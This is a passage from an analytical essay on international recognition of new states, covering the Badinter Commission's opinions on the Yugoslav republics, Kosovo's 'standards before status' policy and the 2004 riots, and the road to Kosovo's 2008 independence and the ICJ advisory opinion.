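The governments' decision to overlook the defect is partly defensible. The legal scholar Marc Weller, whom Craven cites, suggests that they did so because the guarantees went beyond what many Community members gave their own minorities. The League had imposed the same double standard on Iraq. The amendment would also have had little immediate effect, because a self-proclaimed Serb republic held about a third of Croatia and was in practice independent of Zagreb. But Croatia's lack of control there counts against recognition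 under the older test of effective government, which the Community's new conditions had largely replaced.

*Mišljenja Badinterove komisije*, a Serbo-Croat collection of the Commission's opinions taken from a book published in Belgrade in 1994, gives the full text of Opinion 4, on Bosnia. The Bosnian government gave the undertakings asked of it. It accepted the guidelines and the draft convention, promised to apply the main human rights treaties, and said it had no territorial claims on its neighbours. The constitution guaranteed equal rights to Muslims, Serbs and Croats. However, the Serb members of the presidency had not joined these undertakings. Bosnian Serbs had voted in their own plebiscite in November for a common Yugoslav state, and on 9 January, two days before the opinion, their assembly proclaimed a separate republic. The Commission concluded that the population's will for independence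 was not fully established. It suggested that an internationally supervised referendum of all citizens might change that assessment.

None of the five general requirements mentions a popular vote, although the guidelines refer to states that have constituted themselves "on a democratic basis". The Commission therefore held Bosnia back because its people had not shown that they consented to independence, and promises of good government could not make up for that.

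Bosnia held the referendum on 29 February and 1 March 1992. Rich gives a turnout of 63.4 per cent, with more than 99 per cent in favour. The Serbs, about 31 per cent of the population, boycotted it. A clear majority of the electorate had voted for independence, but the Commission's original worry remained because the Serbs had not consented. The Community announced its recognition on 6 April, and the United States recognised Bosnia the next day. Portugal then held the Community's presidency, and its foreign minister, João de Deus Pinheiro, said that Bosnia had met all the criteria. Rich writes that Bosnia "could hardly be described as a state" when the UN admitted it on 22 May.

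Macedonia did more than any other applicant to satisfy the clause on territorial claims. Its assembly amended the constitution on 6 January 1992 to say that the republic had no claims against its neighbours, and its foreign minister promised to refrain from hostile propaganda. The Commission found in Opinion 6 that Macedonia satisfied every test and that its name could not imply a claim on another state. Greece still objected that the name appropriated Greek heritage and threatened Greek territory. Community governments made foreign policy by consensus, so on 15 January they withheld recognition. In May they asked for a name that all parties could accept, and in June they asked for one without the word "Macedonia". The country entered the UN in April 1993 under a provisional name, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", and six Community members established diplomatic relations with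 it that December.

In its declaration on Yugoslavia, the Community had said that it would recognise all republics that fulfilled the conditions. Read plainly, this was a promise, and the governments broke it. They could point to the "political realities" mentioned in the guidelines, but when a test carries that reservation, applicants can know very little about what they will get for passing. Macedonia could amend its constitution, but governing well could not remove an objection to its name. The Commission, which held that recognition only acknowledges a state, later dated Macedonia's statehood from 17 November 1991, almost seventeen months before it took its UN seat.

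Ryngaert and Sobrie (2011), in another article called *Recognition of States*, see the break-up of Yugoslavia as the point when states added moral tests for recognition to the factual ones, and call the resulting practice inconsistent. The clearest evidence is that, within four months, the Community recognised Bosnia, which was sliding into war, but did not recognise Macedonia, which was peaceful and met both the factual and the moral tests.

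### Did recognition spread the war?

In December 1991 Carrington and Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, warned Community governments that recognising some republics early could spread the fighting, above all to Bosnia. Carrington wanted recognition to be the reward for agreeing to a general settlement. A republic that was already recognised would have less reason to make concessions.

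Bosnia's application supports part of this argument. In October its assembly had adopted a platform under which Bosnia would join a new Yugoslav community only if Serbia and Croatia both belonged to it. Once other countries recognised Croatia, that option was gone, and Bosnia had to choose between independence, which its Serb leaders rejected, and a rump state that Serbia would dominate. But Croatia had severed its ties with the federation on 8 October, and the Bosnian Serbs had held their plebiscite in November, so Bosnia was already being forced to choose before any Community government acted. Recognition cannot have caused the war in Croatia, because full-scale fighting began there in September 1991, according to Woźnica (2025) in *Działalność Komisji Badintera w kontekście uznania państw*.

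Hooper and Williams, among others, blame the delay in recognition. They argue that affirming Yugoslavia's territorial integrity was sure to encourage Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian president, to drive non-Serbs out of large areas of Croatia and Bosnia. Supporters of this view can point out that Croatia became calmer after recognition. Rich reports that this improvement led the Community and the United States to consider recognising Bosnia to avert violence there.

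Croatia, however, also had a ceasefire, signed on 2 January, and the UN approved a peacekeeping force for it in February. Bosnia had no comparable protection when it was recognized. Its president, Alija Izetbegović, said that it could not defend its independence without foreign military aid, and the UN's September 1991 arms embargo on Yugoslavia still applied to it. Two cases are too few to separate the causes, but they suggest that the ceasefire and the peacekeepers helped Croatia more than the date of its recognition did.

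Hooper and Williams concede that recognition, too, was sure to bring violence from the Serb minorities. They favor a staged process, and write that the conflicts "might have been avoided" if the Community and the United States had slowly extricated Croatia and Bosnia from Yugoslavia while protecting the Serbs' legitimate interests and building democratic institutions. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint, in the same passage, that recognition came too late, since a process lasting several years would have delayed it further.

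Something like a first stage did take place in July 1991, when the Community brokered an agreement on the island of Brioni under which Slovenia and Croatia suspended their declarations of independence for three months. The doctrine recommends this sort of cooling-off period. According to Woźnica, the agreement ended the war in Slovenia but allowed the federal army to concentrate on the Serb-inhabited parts of Croatia, where the fighting grew worse. Sharing sovereignty also requires a parent state, but on 1 October representatives of Serbia, Montenegro and Serbia's two provinces took over the federal presidency, and by late November the Badinter Commission found that the main federal bodies no longer represented all the republics.

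A defender of the doctrine could fairly reply that Brioni was only a pause, with no new institutions, no guarantees for the Serbs and no foreign troops, and that a fuller process might have done better. But in Kosovo and East Timor, two of the cases on which Hooper and Williams built the doctrine, foreign troops had replaced the parent state's forces before the stages began, and no Community government was prepared to fight its way into Croatia in 1991. The prospects would have been better in 1990, while there was still a working federation to negotiate with, but Woźnica recalls that the Community was then mostly occupied with German unification, the Soviet Union and the Gulf crisis. A fuller process could therefore have done better only if outside powers had acted a year earlier or sent soldiers, and if they had been willing to do either, prompt recognition might have worked as well.

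## Kosovo, 1999 to 2005: standards before status

About 90 per cent of Kosovo's nearly two million people were Albanian, and Slobodan Milošević had ended the province's self-government in 1989. In 1999, after his forces had attacked Albanian civilians while fighting an Albanian rebel army, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days until Yugoslav troops withdrew from Kosovo. Outside powers then sent in soldiers, and the UN took over the government. From 2002 the UN's policy was "standards before status", which meant that Kosovo had to meet eight standards before talks on its status could begin. In 2005 the UN agreed to talks anyway, a few months after reporting that Kosovo had fully met none of the standards.

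### What Resolution 1244 left open

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1244 on 10 June 1999, within hours of the end of NATO's bombing. It authorised a NATO-led force, KFOR, and a civilian administration, UNMIK. UNMIK was to provide "substantial autonomy within the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia", build provisional institutions of self-government, and in time facilitate a political process to determine Kosovo's status. The Council set no date for that process and did not say who would decide or what the options were. The resolution reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, which Belgrade could cite, but it also told UNMIK to take account of the Rambouillet accords, which Kosovo Albanians could cite. Under that failed peace plan from early 1999, an international meeting would have considered status after three years, partly on the basis of the will of the people.

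Chesterman (2001), in *Kosovo in Limbo*, called this silence on Kosovo's relationship to Serbia the central contradiction of UNMIK's mandate. Some UN officials told him that Bernard Kouchner, who ran the mission until January 2001, claimed to read the resolution twice every morning and still had no idea what "substantial autonomy" meant. While Milošević was in power, UNMIK's staff privately assumed that Kosovo would become independent. After he fell in October 2000, Belgrade began to cooperate, and Kouchner's successor, Hans Haekkerup, returned to a stricter reading of the resolution. Chesterman also found general agreement that political considerations with little or no relevance to events in Kosovo would settle its status. If that was right, a UN assessment of how well Kosovo was governed could not decide its status, however fair the assessment was.

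UNMIK's head, the Secretary-General's Special Representative, held all legislative and executive power and controlled the courts. In May 2001 Haekkerup, then Special Representative, issued a Constitutional Framework that passed some of this power to elected bodies. None of the local participants had agreed to the final text, and UNMIK officials had resisted Albanian attempts to include the phrase "will of the people". In November 2001 voters elected a 120-member assembly, with ten seats reserved for Serbs and ten for smaller minorities. The assembly elected Ibrahim Rugova president, and a coalition government under Bajram Rexhepi took office early in 2002. These Provisional Institutions ran areas such as health, education and agriculture. The Special Representative kept control of policing, justice, minority rights and foreign relations, and could overrule the assembly on anything.

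In May 2002 the new UN Special Representative, Michael Steiner, stopped the assembly from adopting a statement on Mitrovica, a northern city divided between Albanians and Serbs, because the subject was his responsibility. He told the deputies that they could discuss such things but not interfere with his executive powers. *Pitting Democratic Standards against Sovereign Rights*, an article written in about 2003, describes Kosovo's president as more of a symbol and calls the charge that the UN mission, UNMIK, had the trappings of a neo-colonial structure "by no means farfetched".

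### From a slogan to 109 goals

Steiner was a German diplomat who had helped carry out the peace agreement in Bosnia. On 24 April 2002, in his first briefing to the Security Council, he presented a list of benchmarks that Kosovo had to reach before anyone discussed its relationship with Belgrade. According to *Kosovo UN Chief* (Lederer, 2002), he called this an "exit strategy" for the UN. The benchmarks included a normal dialogue with Belgrade and a smaller, reformed Kosovo Protection Corps, an emergency service made up of former rebels.

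Three weeks later he summarized the policy for an interviewer as "First standards, then status". RFE/RL's *Yugoslavia* (2002) reports that he refused to give a timeline, saying the pace was mostly up to Kosovo's people and their leaders. He also rejected conditional independence, which some commentators had proposed, and said that the eventual form of autonomy was "not so important". Few people in Kosovo probably agreed with him. The International Crisis Group's *A Kosovo Roadmap* calls final status the overriding issue for the province's inhabitants and says that nobody had done anything to address it.

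Steiner argued publicly that nobody could usefully consider status until Kosovo could administer itself without extensive outside help. *Pitting Democratic Standards against Sovereign Rights* treats the policy as a way to postpone a difficult decision. It notes that East Timor was in far worse political, social and economic condition and could never have become independent under the same rule. It argues that the European Union's real fear was that an independent Kosovo would unsettle Macedonia, Bosnia and the new union of Serbia and Montenegro. Steiner's explanation and the article's are compatible, and the UN's own reviewer later confirmed part of the article's, writing in 2004 that the policy was partly a tool for managing the interim until outside powers were ready to face the question of status.

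Steiner also never promised that meeting the benchmarks would lead to independence. He said only that Kosovo would not return to its pre-1999 position or be partitioned. Institutions that met every benchmark would have earned a discussion of Kosovo's status, in which Serbia would take part.

The policy acquired a date and some detail in its second year. On 5 November 2003 Steiner's successor, the former Finnish prime minister Harri Holkeri, launched a mechanism for reviewing progress, and western governments announced that they would judge in the middle of 2005 whether talks could begin. The review covered eight fields:

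- functioning democratic institutions
- the rule of law
- freedom of movement
- the return of displaced people and the rights of minority communities
- the economy
- property rights, including cultural heritage
- dialogue with Belgrade
- the Kosovo Protection Corps

On 10 December Holkeri and Rexhepi published *Standards for Kosovo*, a ten-page document that divided the eight fields into 109 goals. Holkeri said the standards described "a normal society" (UN News, *UN envoy urges Kosovo to aim for standards of 'normal society'*, 2003). In his speech at the launch, carried by ReliefWeb, he apologised for the document's lack of an introduction, on which the parties could not agree, and for the absence of the Kosovo Serbs' representatives.

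The Security Council backed the standards that month and asked for a plan showing how the institutions would meet them. UNMIK drafted most of the plan, in consultation with Kosovo's government. On 3 March 2004 Kosovo Serb leaders and representatives of the Serbian government formally refused to take part, calling the plan a road map to independence.

### The riots of March 2004

On 17 March, two weeks after that refusal, Albanian crowds began attacking Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo. Two days earlier, someone had shot a Serb youth in Čaglavica, a village near Pristina, and Serbs had blocked the main road south in protest. On 16 March, at least two Albanian children drowned in the river Ibar. Albanian media blamed Serbs, although investigators had not established what had happened. About 18,000 Albanians had already been demonstrating that day against the arrest of former rebels.

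The United Nations (2004) reported at the end of April that nineteen people had died in the riots, eleven of them Albanians and eight Serbs, and that 954 had been injured, in addition to 184 police officers and soldiers. Rioters damaged or destroyed about 730 houses and 36 Orthodox churches, monasteries and other religious or cultural sites, some dating from the fourteenth century. In less than 48 hours they drove out 4,100 people, over four-fifths of them Serbs. That was more than the 3,664 members of minorities who had returned in all of 2003.

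The demonstrations seemed spontaneous at first, but the UN concluded that organised groups had quickly taken them over to drive out the remaining Serbs. Rexhepi called for an end to the violence on the first day, and on the second he went to Čaglavica and persuaded the crowd to lift its siege. Other ministers and party officials blamed Serb roadblocks, Serbian politicians or UNMIK, and several used the occasion to demand independence. The UN suspected that some municipal officials had actively encouraged the rioters. The episode reflected badly on institutions that were two years into a programme meant to show that they would protect minorities.

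It was no better an advertisement for the examiners. KFOR and UNMIK controlled security in Kosovo, and their response was slow and confused.

UNMIK published its implementation plan on 31 March, as scheduled, after revising it to account for the riots. The plan was 120 pages long, according to IWPR's *Kosovo* (2005). The new material included six urgent actions on returns, among them paying for reconstruction and disciplining officials who had failed to respond properly during the violence. It also set deadlines, including the end of 2004 for rebuilding all the destroyed property. The Security Council then made the plan the basis for assessing the government's progress.

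UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat, to review the whole international effort. In *Letter dated 17 November 2004 from the Secretary-General*, Annan (2004) sent Eide's report to the Security Council with his own recommendations. Eide found that "standards before status" lacked credibility. He found that both communities saw the standards as unachievable in the short term and so doubted that foreign governments meant what they said. He thought the foreign officials doubted it too, since they repeated the "mantra" with "little conviction". He considered the implementation plan a useful overview of what a modern democracy needs, but so detailed and ambitious that it was absurd as a precondition for talks.

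He also thought the policy undermined itself. Good institutions depend on people feeling that they own them, and Kosovo's politicians did not know what they owned or what they were supposed to govern. Unemployment was 60 to 70 per cent, and donors were losing interest. An Albanian student told him, "you gave us freedom, but not a future". Eide recommended replacing the policy at once with a short list of priorities, mainly security, returns, reconstruction and more local self-government for Serbs. Work on the full standards would continue during the talks on status and after them. He argued that preparations for those talks could not wait much longer and that there would be no ideal moment to start.

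Annan kept the eight standards as the official basis of policy but adopted the idea of priorities, so the requirements were lower eight months after the riots than before them. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, soon wrote that full implementation was not a realistic expectation, and that Kosovo's government would have to show progress and engagement in the priority areas.

### From goal to grade

Freedom of movement shows how the system worked. The International Aid Network's *Freedom of Movement*, a page reproducing part of the implementation plan, begins with the goal that everyone in Kosovo can "travel, work and live in safety", whatever their ethnic background, and use their own language anywhere. The plan then lists priority actions for the authorities: reaching out to minorities to rebuild trust, setting up a system for communities to request place names in their own language, and providing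 interpreters and translated documents.

The Special Representative gave the grade in a technical assessment, which the UN attached to the Secretary-General's quarterly reports. According to the assessment dated 30 April 2005 (United Nations, 2005), freedom of movement had improved in every municipality except northern Mitrovica. The main evidence was a survey in mid-April, in which international police officers interviewed 185 members of minorities, most of them Serbs. Of these, 92 per cent said they travelled outside their home areas. Among those who did, 8 per cent used escorts, 9 per cent used UN transport, and the rest went by private car or public transport. Five people said they had been victims of crime while travelling in the previous six months, and only one had told the police.

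The share who said they could travel safely rose from 41 per cent in March to 64 per cent in April. Conditions are unlikely to have improved that much in about a month, and in a sample of 185 much of the rise may reflect who happened to answer. Police officers asked the questions, which may have affected the answers. Even on these figures, more than a third of respondents did not feel able to travel safely, six years after the war. The assessment listed remaining tasks, including more bus routes to minority areas, more minority drivers and quicker prosecutions of people who obstructed travel.

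In August 2006 Kosovo's government took over the special train and buses that UNMIK had run for minorities since 2001. UN News' *In step forward, Kosovo Government takes over minority transportation from UN* (2006) presents the agreement as fulfilling one of the priorities under the standards. The agreement transferred real responsibility, and minority representatives had a say in it. The goal, however, was for Serbs in Kosovo to be able to use ordinary buses instead of special ones.

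The gap between actions and results was wider for returns. The goal was that all displaced people who wished to come back could do so "in safety and dignity", but 139 people returned in the first three months of 2005. According to IAN's *Municipal Returns Strategy Policy Paper*, each municipality had to write and carry out a returns strategy every year from 2004. By April 2005, 19 municipalities had endorsed one, all but one of the others had a draft, and 26 had opened returns offices. The government had budgeted €10.5 million, and ministers had visited displaced people in Montenegro and Macedonia.

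Estimates of the number of Serbs who had left since 1999 ranged from 150,000 to 350,000, and the usual figure was 200,000. Even at the much faster pace of 2003, bringing back that many people would have taken more than fifty years. In the town of Kačanik, the municipal assembly rejected its strategy for returns altogether, arguing that the local Serbs had committed crimes before they left.

Grading the strategies still had some merit. A government can control its own budget and offices, but it cannot make a family in Belgrade decide to come home, so counting returnees would have held Kosovo's government responsible for decisions made elsewhere. An assessment of minorities' situation on IAN's website also warned against using numerical benchmarks early on, because the quality of the first returns mattered more than the quantity. The drawback of grading strategies was that the government got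 credit for effort that had not yet changed much for anyone.

### Who set the tests and who could spoil them

UNMIK wrote most of the plan, and its head assessed the results. Kosovo's ministers co-chaired the working groups, and diplomats from the Contact Group (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia) could attend, but no independent body assessed the results. *From Benchmarking to Final Status* (2005) describes the policy as an attempt to measure local institutions against "imported" standards. The League of Nations had similarly relied on Britain's assurances about Iraq, although Britain was at least reporting on a government formally separate from its own administration.

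UNMIK had reasons to mark Kosovo too low or too high. Low marks justified postponing a decision that its member governments did not want to take, while high marks showed that the mission was succeeding and could end. The assessments record details such as painted-over road signs, looted houses and the electricity company's failure to hire minorities (under 1.5 per cent of its staff), and they don't read like propaganda for either purpose. The more serious problem is that the marks covered UNMIK's own work. Police and courts were powers reserved to UNMIK, and international investigators handled the most important cases from the riots, yet the assessments listed the unfinished prosecutions among the shortfalls in Kosovo's rule of law.

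Several standards also depended on people who wanted Kosovo to fail to meet them. Dialogue with Belgrade required Belgrade to take part, and minority participation required Serbs to take their seats, apply for jobs and vote. If Serbs believed that the standards led to independence, as their leaders said in March 2004, they could help delay it by staying away. *Kosovo's Fifth Anniversary* (van Meurs and Weiss, 2004) argued that the policy gave only one of the parties an incentive, and did so only if the policy prejudged the status it was supposed to leave open.

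The April 2005 assessment lists many of the results. Serbs held ten reserved seats in the assembly, but the party with eight of them had not taken up the government posts kept open for it and was apparently waiting for a signal from Belgrade. Three senior positions had no Serb nominee. Of 200 applicants to become judges or prosecutors, four were Serbs, partly because candidates stood to lose pension rights in Serbia. Serbian-funded offices, schools and clinics operated alongside the official ones in 13 municipalities.

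Obstruction is only part of the explanation. Many Serbs lived in enclaves under military guard, and after March 2004 they had good reason to distrust both the government and the foreigners protecting them. Belgrade strongly influenced their leaders, which Serbs in quieter places such as Gnjilane sometimes resented. By staying away, however, Serbs gave up their influence over how UNMIK wrote the plan, and Eide warned that they could lose the international sympathy they had gained because of the riots.

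The boycott delayed Kosovo's progress but did not stop it, because the UN dropped its demand for full compliance. If passing a test requires an opponent's cooperation, the opponent has a veto. The only ways to avoid this are to lower the passing mark or to grade one side's effort, and UNMIK did both.

### UNMIK's own conduct

UNMIK required Kosovo's leaders to answer to voters and obey the courts, but did neither itself. Chesterman wrote in 2001 that the mission was "neither democratically legitimate nor accountable in any way to the local population". At the time, the mission was holding suspected terrorists without trial by order of its head, some of them for over a year. Chesterman found the staff divided between those who thought human rights and the rule of law were central to building institutions and those who put peace and security first.

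Kosovo's ombudsperson made the same complaint officially. UNMIK had created the post in 2000 to investigate abuses by public authorities, including UNMIK itself, and the first holder was Marek Antoni Nowicki, a Polish lawyer. In 2001 he examined a regulation that gave UNMIK's staff immunity from legal process for official acts and exempted KFOR from the jurisdiction of Kosovo's courts. He concluded that it broke international human rights standards because people with claims against either body had no independent court to hear them. He went much further in his 2002 annual report, writing that UNMIK was not organised on democratic principles, did not work in accordance with the rule of law and did not respect important human rights norms. He could recommend changes but could not compel UNMIK to make them.

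UNMIK defended immunity as normal for UN missions, which could hardly function if local courts could try their staff for doing their jobs, and pointed out that the Secretary-General could waive it. It defended detention by executive order as an emergency measure while witnesses were afraid and ethnic violence was still frequent. Both arguments have force for a mission that observes a ceasefire, but they are weaker for one that runs the police, the courts and the tax system, because immunity then covers the government. In 2006 UNMIK ended the ombudsperson's jurisdiction over it and set up a human rights panel whose findings were only advisory.

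UNMIK's double standard did not make the standards wrong, since Serbs needed safe roads regardless. But it did practical harm, because Kosovo's politicians were learning about accountable government from an administration that ruled without it. They also answered both to voters, who could remove them, and to UNMIK's head, who could overrule them and graded them every three months. Turnout fell from 79 per cent in the local elections of 2000 to 54 per cent in those of 2002, though fatigue and the poor economy probably explain much of the decline. Knoll's *Legitimacy and UN-Administration of Territory* lists corruption, local obstruction and a lack of transparency among the many reasons such administrations lose authority.

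### The decision to open talks

By the spring of 2005 Kosovo's leaders had a better record. On 8 March the UN war crimes tribunal in The Hague indicted the prime minister, Ramush Haradinaj, a former rebel commander whom it later acquitted. He resigned at once, asked people to stay calm and surrendered the next day. A new government took office without disorder. Politicians had also begun to routinely condemn attacks on minorities.

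In May Annan reported that none of the eight standards "has been entirely fulfilled", with shortfalls in the most important areas. In the same report he announced the comprehensive review that would decide whether talks could begin. The reviewer was to consider "the actual political realities as well as the formal preconditions". The European Community had similarly allowed itself in 1991 to weigh political realities alongside its formal conditions. Annan insisted that the outcome was not a foregone conclusion, and appointed Eide to conduct the review.

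In October 2005, Eide reported that progress on the standards had been uneven, and described the foundation for a multi-ethnic society as "grim". Kosovo had gone from almost nothing in 1999 to working institutions and a body of law, but the justice system was weak, and reconciliation between Albanians and Serbs had not started. He still recommended opening talks on status.

He explained his reasons in an interview with RFE/RL. A political process was now under way, and he thought stopping it would be counterproductive. A delay of a few months would probably not produce much more progress on the standards. Everyone needed clarity, including Serbs deciding whether to return and even Belgrade, which would find the subject difficult at any time. He also said foreign governments should settle the question while they still had enough people in Kosovo to manage the consequences. He advised negotiators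 not to rush, but said nobody should be able to block the process once it had begun. The Security Council agreed on 24 October, and Annan chose the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari to lead the talks.

Only one of these reasons concerns Kosovo's performance, and it is essentially that the test had stopped producing results. Many observers have concluded that the riots did more than the standards to bring about the talks. Eide anticipated the charge in 2004, when he wrote that a new strategy "will certainly not mean that violence is rewarded". But the riots had prompted his first report, and in it he repeatedly based his arguments on the danger of more riots. He warned that frustration would grow while KFOR shrank, and that small adjustments to the policy would increase the risk of violence.

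The dates complicate this reading. Western governments had scheduled the review for mid-2005 four months before the riots, and it took place roughly on time. But the riots changed the answer that the reviewer could safely give. Before March 2004 he could have found the standards unmet and told Kosovo to try again in two years, but afterwards a refusal would have meant relying on a reduced KFOR, which had already failed once, to contain the reaction. Kosovo's compliance with the standards explains the decision less well, because the government's record was worst on relations with the Serbs, the area that the riots had damaged most and to which the UN gave the most weight.

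The riots also hurt the Albanians, who lost sympathy abroad and had to accept wide self-government for Serb areas as part of any settlement, which few of their leaders had wanted. Still, a hardliner in Pristina could reasonably have noticed that two days of arson had created an argument for acting on the review date, which was all that two years of committees had produced. The international officials assessing Kosovo could not risk failing it, so they had lost control of the assessment, and Kosovo's leaders could see this.

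### What the standards achieved

In *Standards*, a press release from its final period in charge, UNMIK reported that Kosovo had made progress on all 109 goals, and a lot of progress on many. It cited as proof the "increasing normality of life for most people in Kosovo". It conceded that corruption, justice and minority returns were still problems, and regretted that Kosovo Serbs, whom the programme was supposed to benefit, had never taken an active part.

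Some progress on every goal is a low standard for four years, and UNMIK was assessing its own programme. Life would probably have become more normal anyway as the war receded. But the detailed record from April 2005 includes improvements that required deliberate work.

| Field | What had improved by April 2005 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic institutions | 15 of 27 municipalities had met their targets for employing minorities | Minorities held 10.2 per cent of jobs in central institutions, against a target of 16.6 per cent |
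| Rule of law | Kosovo's own multi-ethnic police force commanded 27 of 32 stations | Serbs made up 5.2 per cent of judges and 2.3 per cent of prosecutors |
| Economy | Eight of 18 required laws and regulations were in place | Incomes were low and unemployment high |
| Dialogue with Belgrade | Talks on practical matters had resumed after more than a year | The presidents of Serbia and Kosovo had not yet met |

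The standards generally worked best where the government could act alone, by passing a law, hiring staff or adopting rules of procedure, and worst where they required Albanians and Serbs to trust each other. That would be a respectable result for a programme of administrative reform, but status was made conditional to find out whether an Albanian majority would treat Serbs decently once it ruled them. The best evidence of that by 2005 was still how crowds and politicians had behaved in March 2004.

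The threat to withhold status talks may also have contributed little. Eide saw real progress in the summer of 2004 and attributed most of it to international pressure. But by then the pressure came with a nearer date, fewer demands and a clearer suggestion that talks would follow, whereas the policy Steiner announced in 2002 covered eight fields and had no timetable or stated reward. This supports a modest version of conditionality, in which those who set the conditions ask for a few things the candidate can deliver and say what happens next.

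The standards outlasted the policy. In January 2006, shortly before the talks on status began, a partnership agreement between the European Union and Kosovo took over all 109 goals, which became steps towards eventual membership of the Union. That November, an action plan drafted by Kosovo's government replaced UNMIK's.

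## Kosovo since 2005: independence and incomplete recognition

Talks on Kosovo's status began in Vienna in February 2006. A year later, with no agreement in sight, the UN envoy Martti Ahtisaari recommended independence under foreign supervision. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008 without the consent of Serbia or the Security Council. Kosovo says about 120 states have recognised it, a figure Serbia disputes. Five members of the European Union still do not recognise it, and it has no seat at the UN.

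### Ahtisaari's proposal

The Contact Group's guiding principles, issued in November 2005 before the talks began, ruled out a return to the situation before March 1999, partition, and union with any other state. That left some form of autonomy, which Serbia wanted, or independence, which was all that Kosovo's delegation would accept. The negotiators also discussed practical matters such as local government and church property, but made little progress because nearly every dispute turned out to be about Kosovo's status.

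Ahtisaari gave both sides a draft settlement in February 2007. According to Bolton and Visoka, Kosovo accepted it in principle and asked for small changes, while Vojislav Koštunica, the Serbian prime minister, rejected it and wanted to discuss autonomy again. Ahtisaari decided that more talks would achieve nothing. In *Letter dated 26 March 2007 from the Secretary-General*, Ban (2007), Annan's successor, sent Ahtisaari's report to the Security Council and fully supported it.

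Ahtisaari argued for independence by ruling out the other options. Serbia had exercised no authority in Kosovo for eight years, and he thought it could not return without provoking violence. UNMIK could not stay in charge either, because it had not built a viable economy and had created institutions that raised hopes of self-government it could not satisfy. Kosovo's unclear status also cut it off from international lenders and discouraged foreign investors.

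He did not claim that Kosovo had earned independence. He wrote that its capacity to protect minorities, develop democracy and revive its economy on its own was "still limited", and gave this as a reason for supervision. He also thought that its institutions would become fully accountable only after independence. This reversed the policy of "standards before status" by making a decision on status a condition for good government. Knoll similarly criticised the old policy, arguing that conditionality and the idea of earned sovereignty had left the conflict "frozen rather than resolved".

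The economic part of Ahtisaari's argument is easier to accept than the rest. A territory of uncertain status struggles to borrow, but nobody could know whether Albanian politicians would treat Serbs better once they no longer had to satisfy the UN. His settlement therefore included legal protections for minorities. It made Albanian and Serbian the official languages, reserved assembly seats for minorities, and required laws that particularly affected them to have the support of most of the minority deputies voting.

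The settlement also provided for six new or much larger Serb-majority municipalities. Serb-majority municipalities would gain powers over hospitals and higher education, a say in choosing the local police commander, and the right to take money from Serbia if they did so openly. The Serbian Orthodox Church would keep its property and receive tax privileges, and protective zones would surround more than forty religious and cultural sites. Refugees could return to anywhere in Kosovo, not only to their old homes.

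A steering group of foreign governments would appoint an International Civilian Representative to supervise all this. The Representative would not run Kosovo, but could annul its laws and dismiss its officials, much like the High Representative in Bosnia. A European Union mission would investigate and prosecute sensitive crimes, and NATO troops would stay. Kosovo could have a security force of at most 2,500 active members. It could not make territorial claims on other states or unite with any state or part of one, which ruled out joining Albania.

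In earned sovereignty terms, these limits are constrained sovereignty. They also addressed the commitment problem, since the supervisor would keep real powers after independence and leave only when the steering group found that Kosovo had carried out the settlement.

### Deadlock in the Security Council

Russia held that both parties had to agree to any status, which let Serbia block independence indefinitely. DW's *Kosovo Tensions Rise* reports that President Vladimir Putin feared independence would set a precedent for secession elsewhere. China was also uneasy about interfering with a state's territorial integrity, though it was unclear whether it would vote against independence.

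The western sponsors repeatedly weakened their draft resolution to win Russia over. The version of 20 June 2007 gave Serbia and Kosovo another 120 days to negotiate, after which Ahtisaari's arrangements would take effect unless the Council decided otherwise. *July 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007), by the independent organisation Security Council Report, noted that the draft did not endorse his conclusion about independence. The draft would have given Kosovo most of the institutions of a state and left each government to decide whether to recognise it.

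In July the sponsors also removed the automatic step at the end of the 120 days. Russia still regarded the text as a continuation of the Ahtisaari plan, and its ambassador put the chances of adoption at zero, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No.3* (2007). Slovakia, a sponsor in June, would have voted for the July text but did not sponsor it because its parliament did not want a close association with an independent Kosovo. On 20 July the United States and the European sponsors gave up without a vote, citing the threat of a Russian veto, RFE/RL (2007) reported.

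Diplomats from the European Union, Russia and the United States then led another round of talks, from August to December. Serbia offered Kosovo most of the powers and symbols usually reserved for sovereign countries. Kosovo's leaders again insisted on independence, because they had already compromised in the Ahtisaari plan, which they had taken for the final settlement. On 7 December the mediators reported that neither side would give way on sovereignty.

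Neither side had much reason to compromise. Russia's support allowed Serbia to reject Kosovo's independence with few consequences, and by July the United States had made clear it would recognise an independent Kosovo. Because the two sides could not agree on independence, outside governments had to choose between their demands.

### The declaration and the advisory opinion

On 17 February 2008, 109 of the Kosovo assembly's 120 deputies voted for independence, while the Serb deputies stayed away. The declaration described Kosovo as a democratic, secular and multi-ethnic republic, accepted every obligation in the Ahtisaari plan, and invited the European Union and NATO to carry out their parts of it. The deputies also declared these commitments irrevocable and said other states were entitled to rely on them.

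Iraq had made similar promises in 1932 under the League's guarantee, but Kosovo bound itself to a plan that the Security Council had not adopted. The supervisor's authority therefore came from Kosovo's consent and the support of friendly governments. Resolution 1244 also remained in force, and UNMIK stayed in Kosovo. Bolton and Visoka describe the result as a set of missions with conflicting positions. The supervisor's office treated Kosovo as independent, while UNMIK and the new European Union mission were officially neutral on its status. In the north, UNMIK's presence helped Serbia's parallel institutions continue.

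Serbia took the declaration to the UN General Assembly, which in October 2008 asked the International Court of Justice whether it complied with international law. On 22 July 2010 the Court found, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had broken no applicable rule. It reasoned that general international law does not prohibit declarations of independence and that Resolution 1244 had not reserved the final decision on status to the Security Council. In the most contested part of its reasoning, the Court held that the deputies had acted as representatives of Kosovo's people, outside the UN's interim system, so the legal limits on the Provisional Institutions did not apply to them.

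The Court did not decide whether Kosovo was a state, whether its people had a right to secede, or whether other governments had acted lawfully in recognising it. A lawful declaration does not necessarily create a state. Few governments changed their position immediately. Sixty-nine UN members had recognised Kosovo when the Court ruled, and Bolton and Visoka counted 70 in October.

### The reasons governments gave

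Governments that refused to recognize Kosovo mostly cited Serbia's territorial integrity. They argued that international law allows secession only for colonies, and that secession without the parent state's consent should have no legal effect. Neither argument depends on how Kosovo is governed, so if these governments meant what they said, Kosovo could not have won their recognition by governing better.

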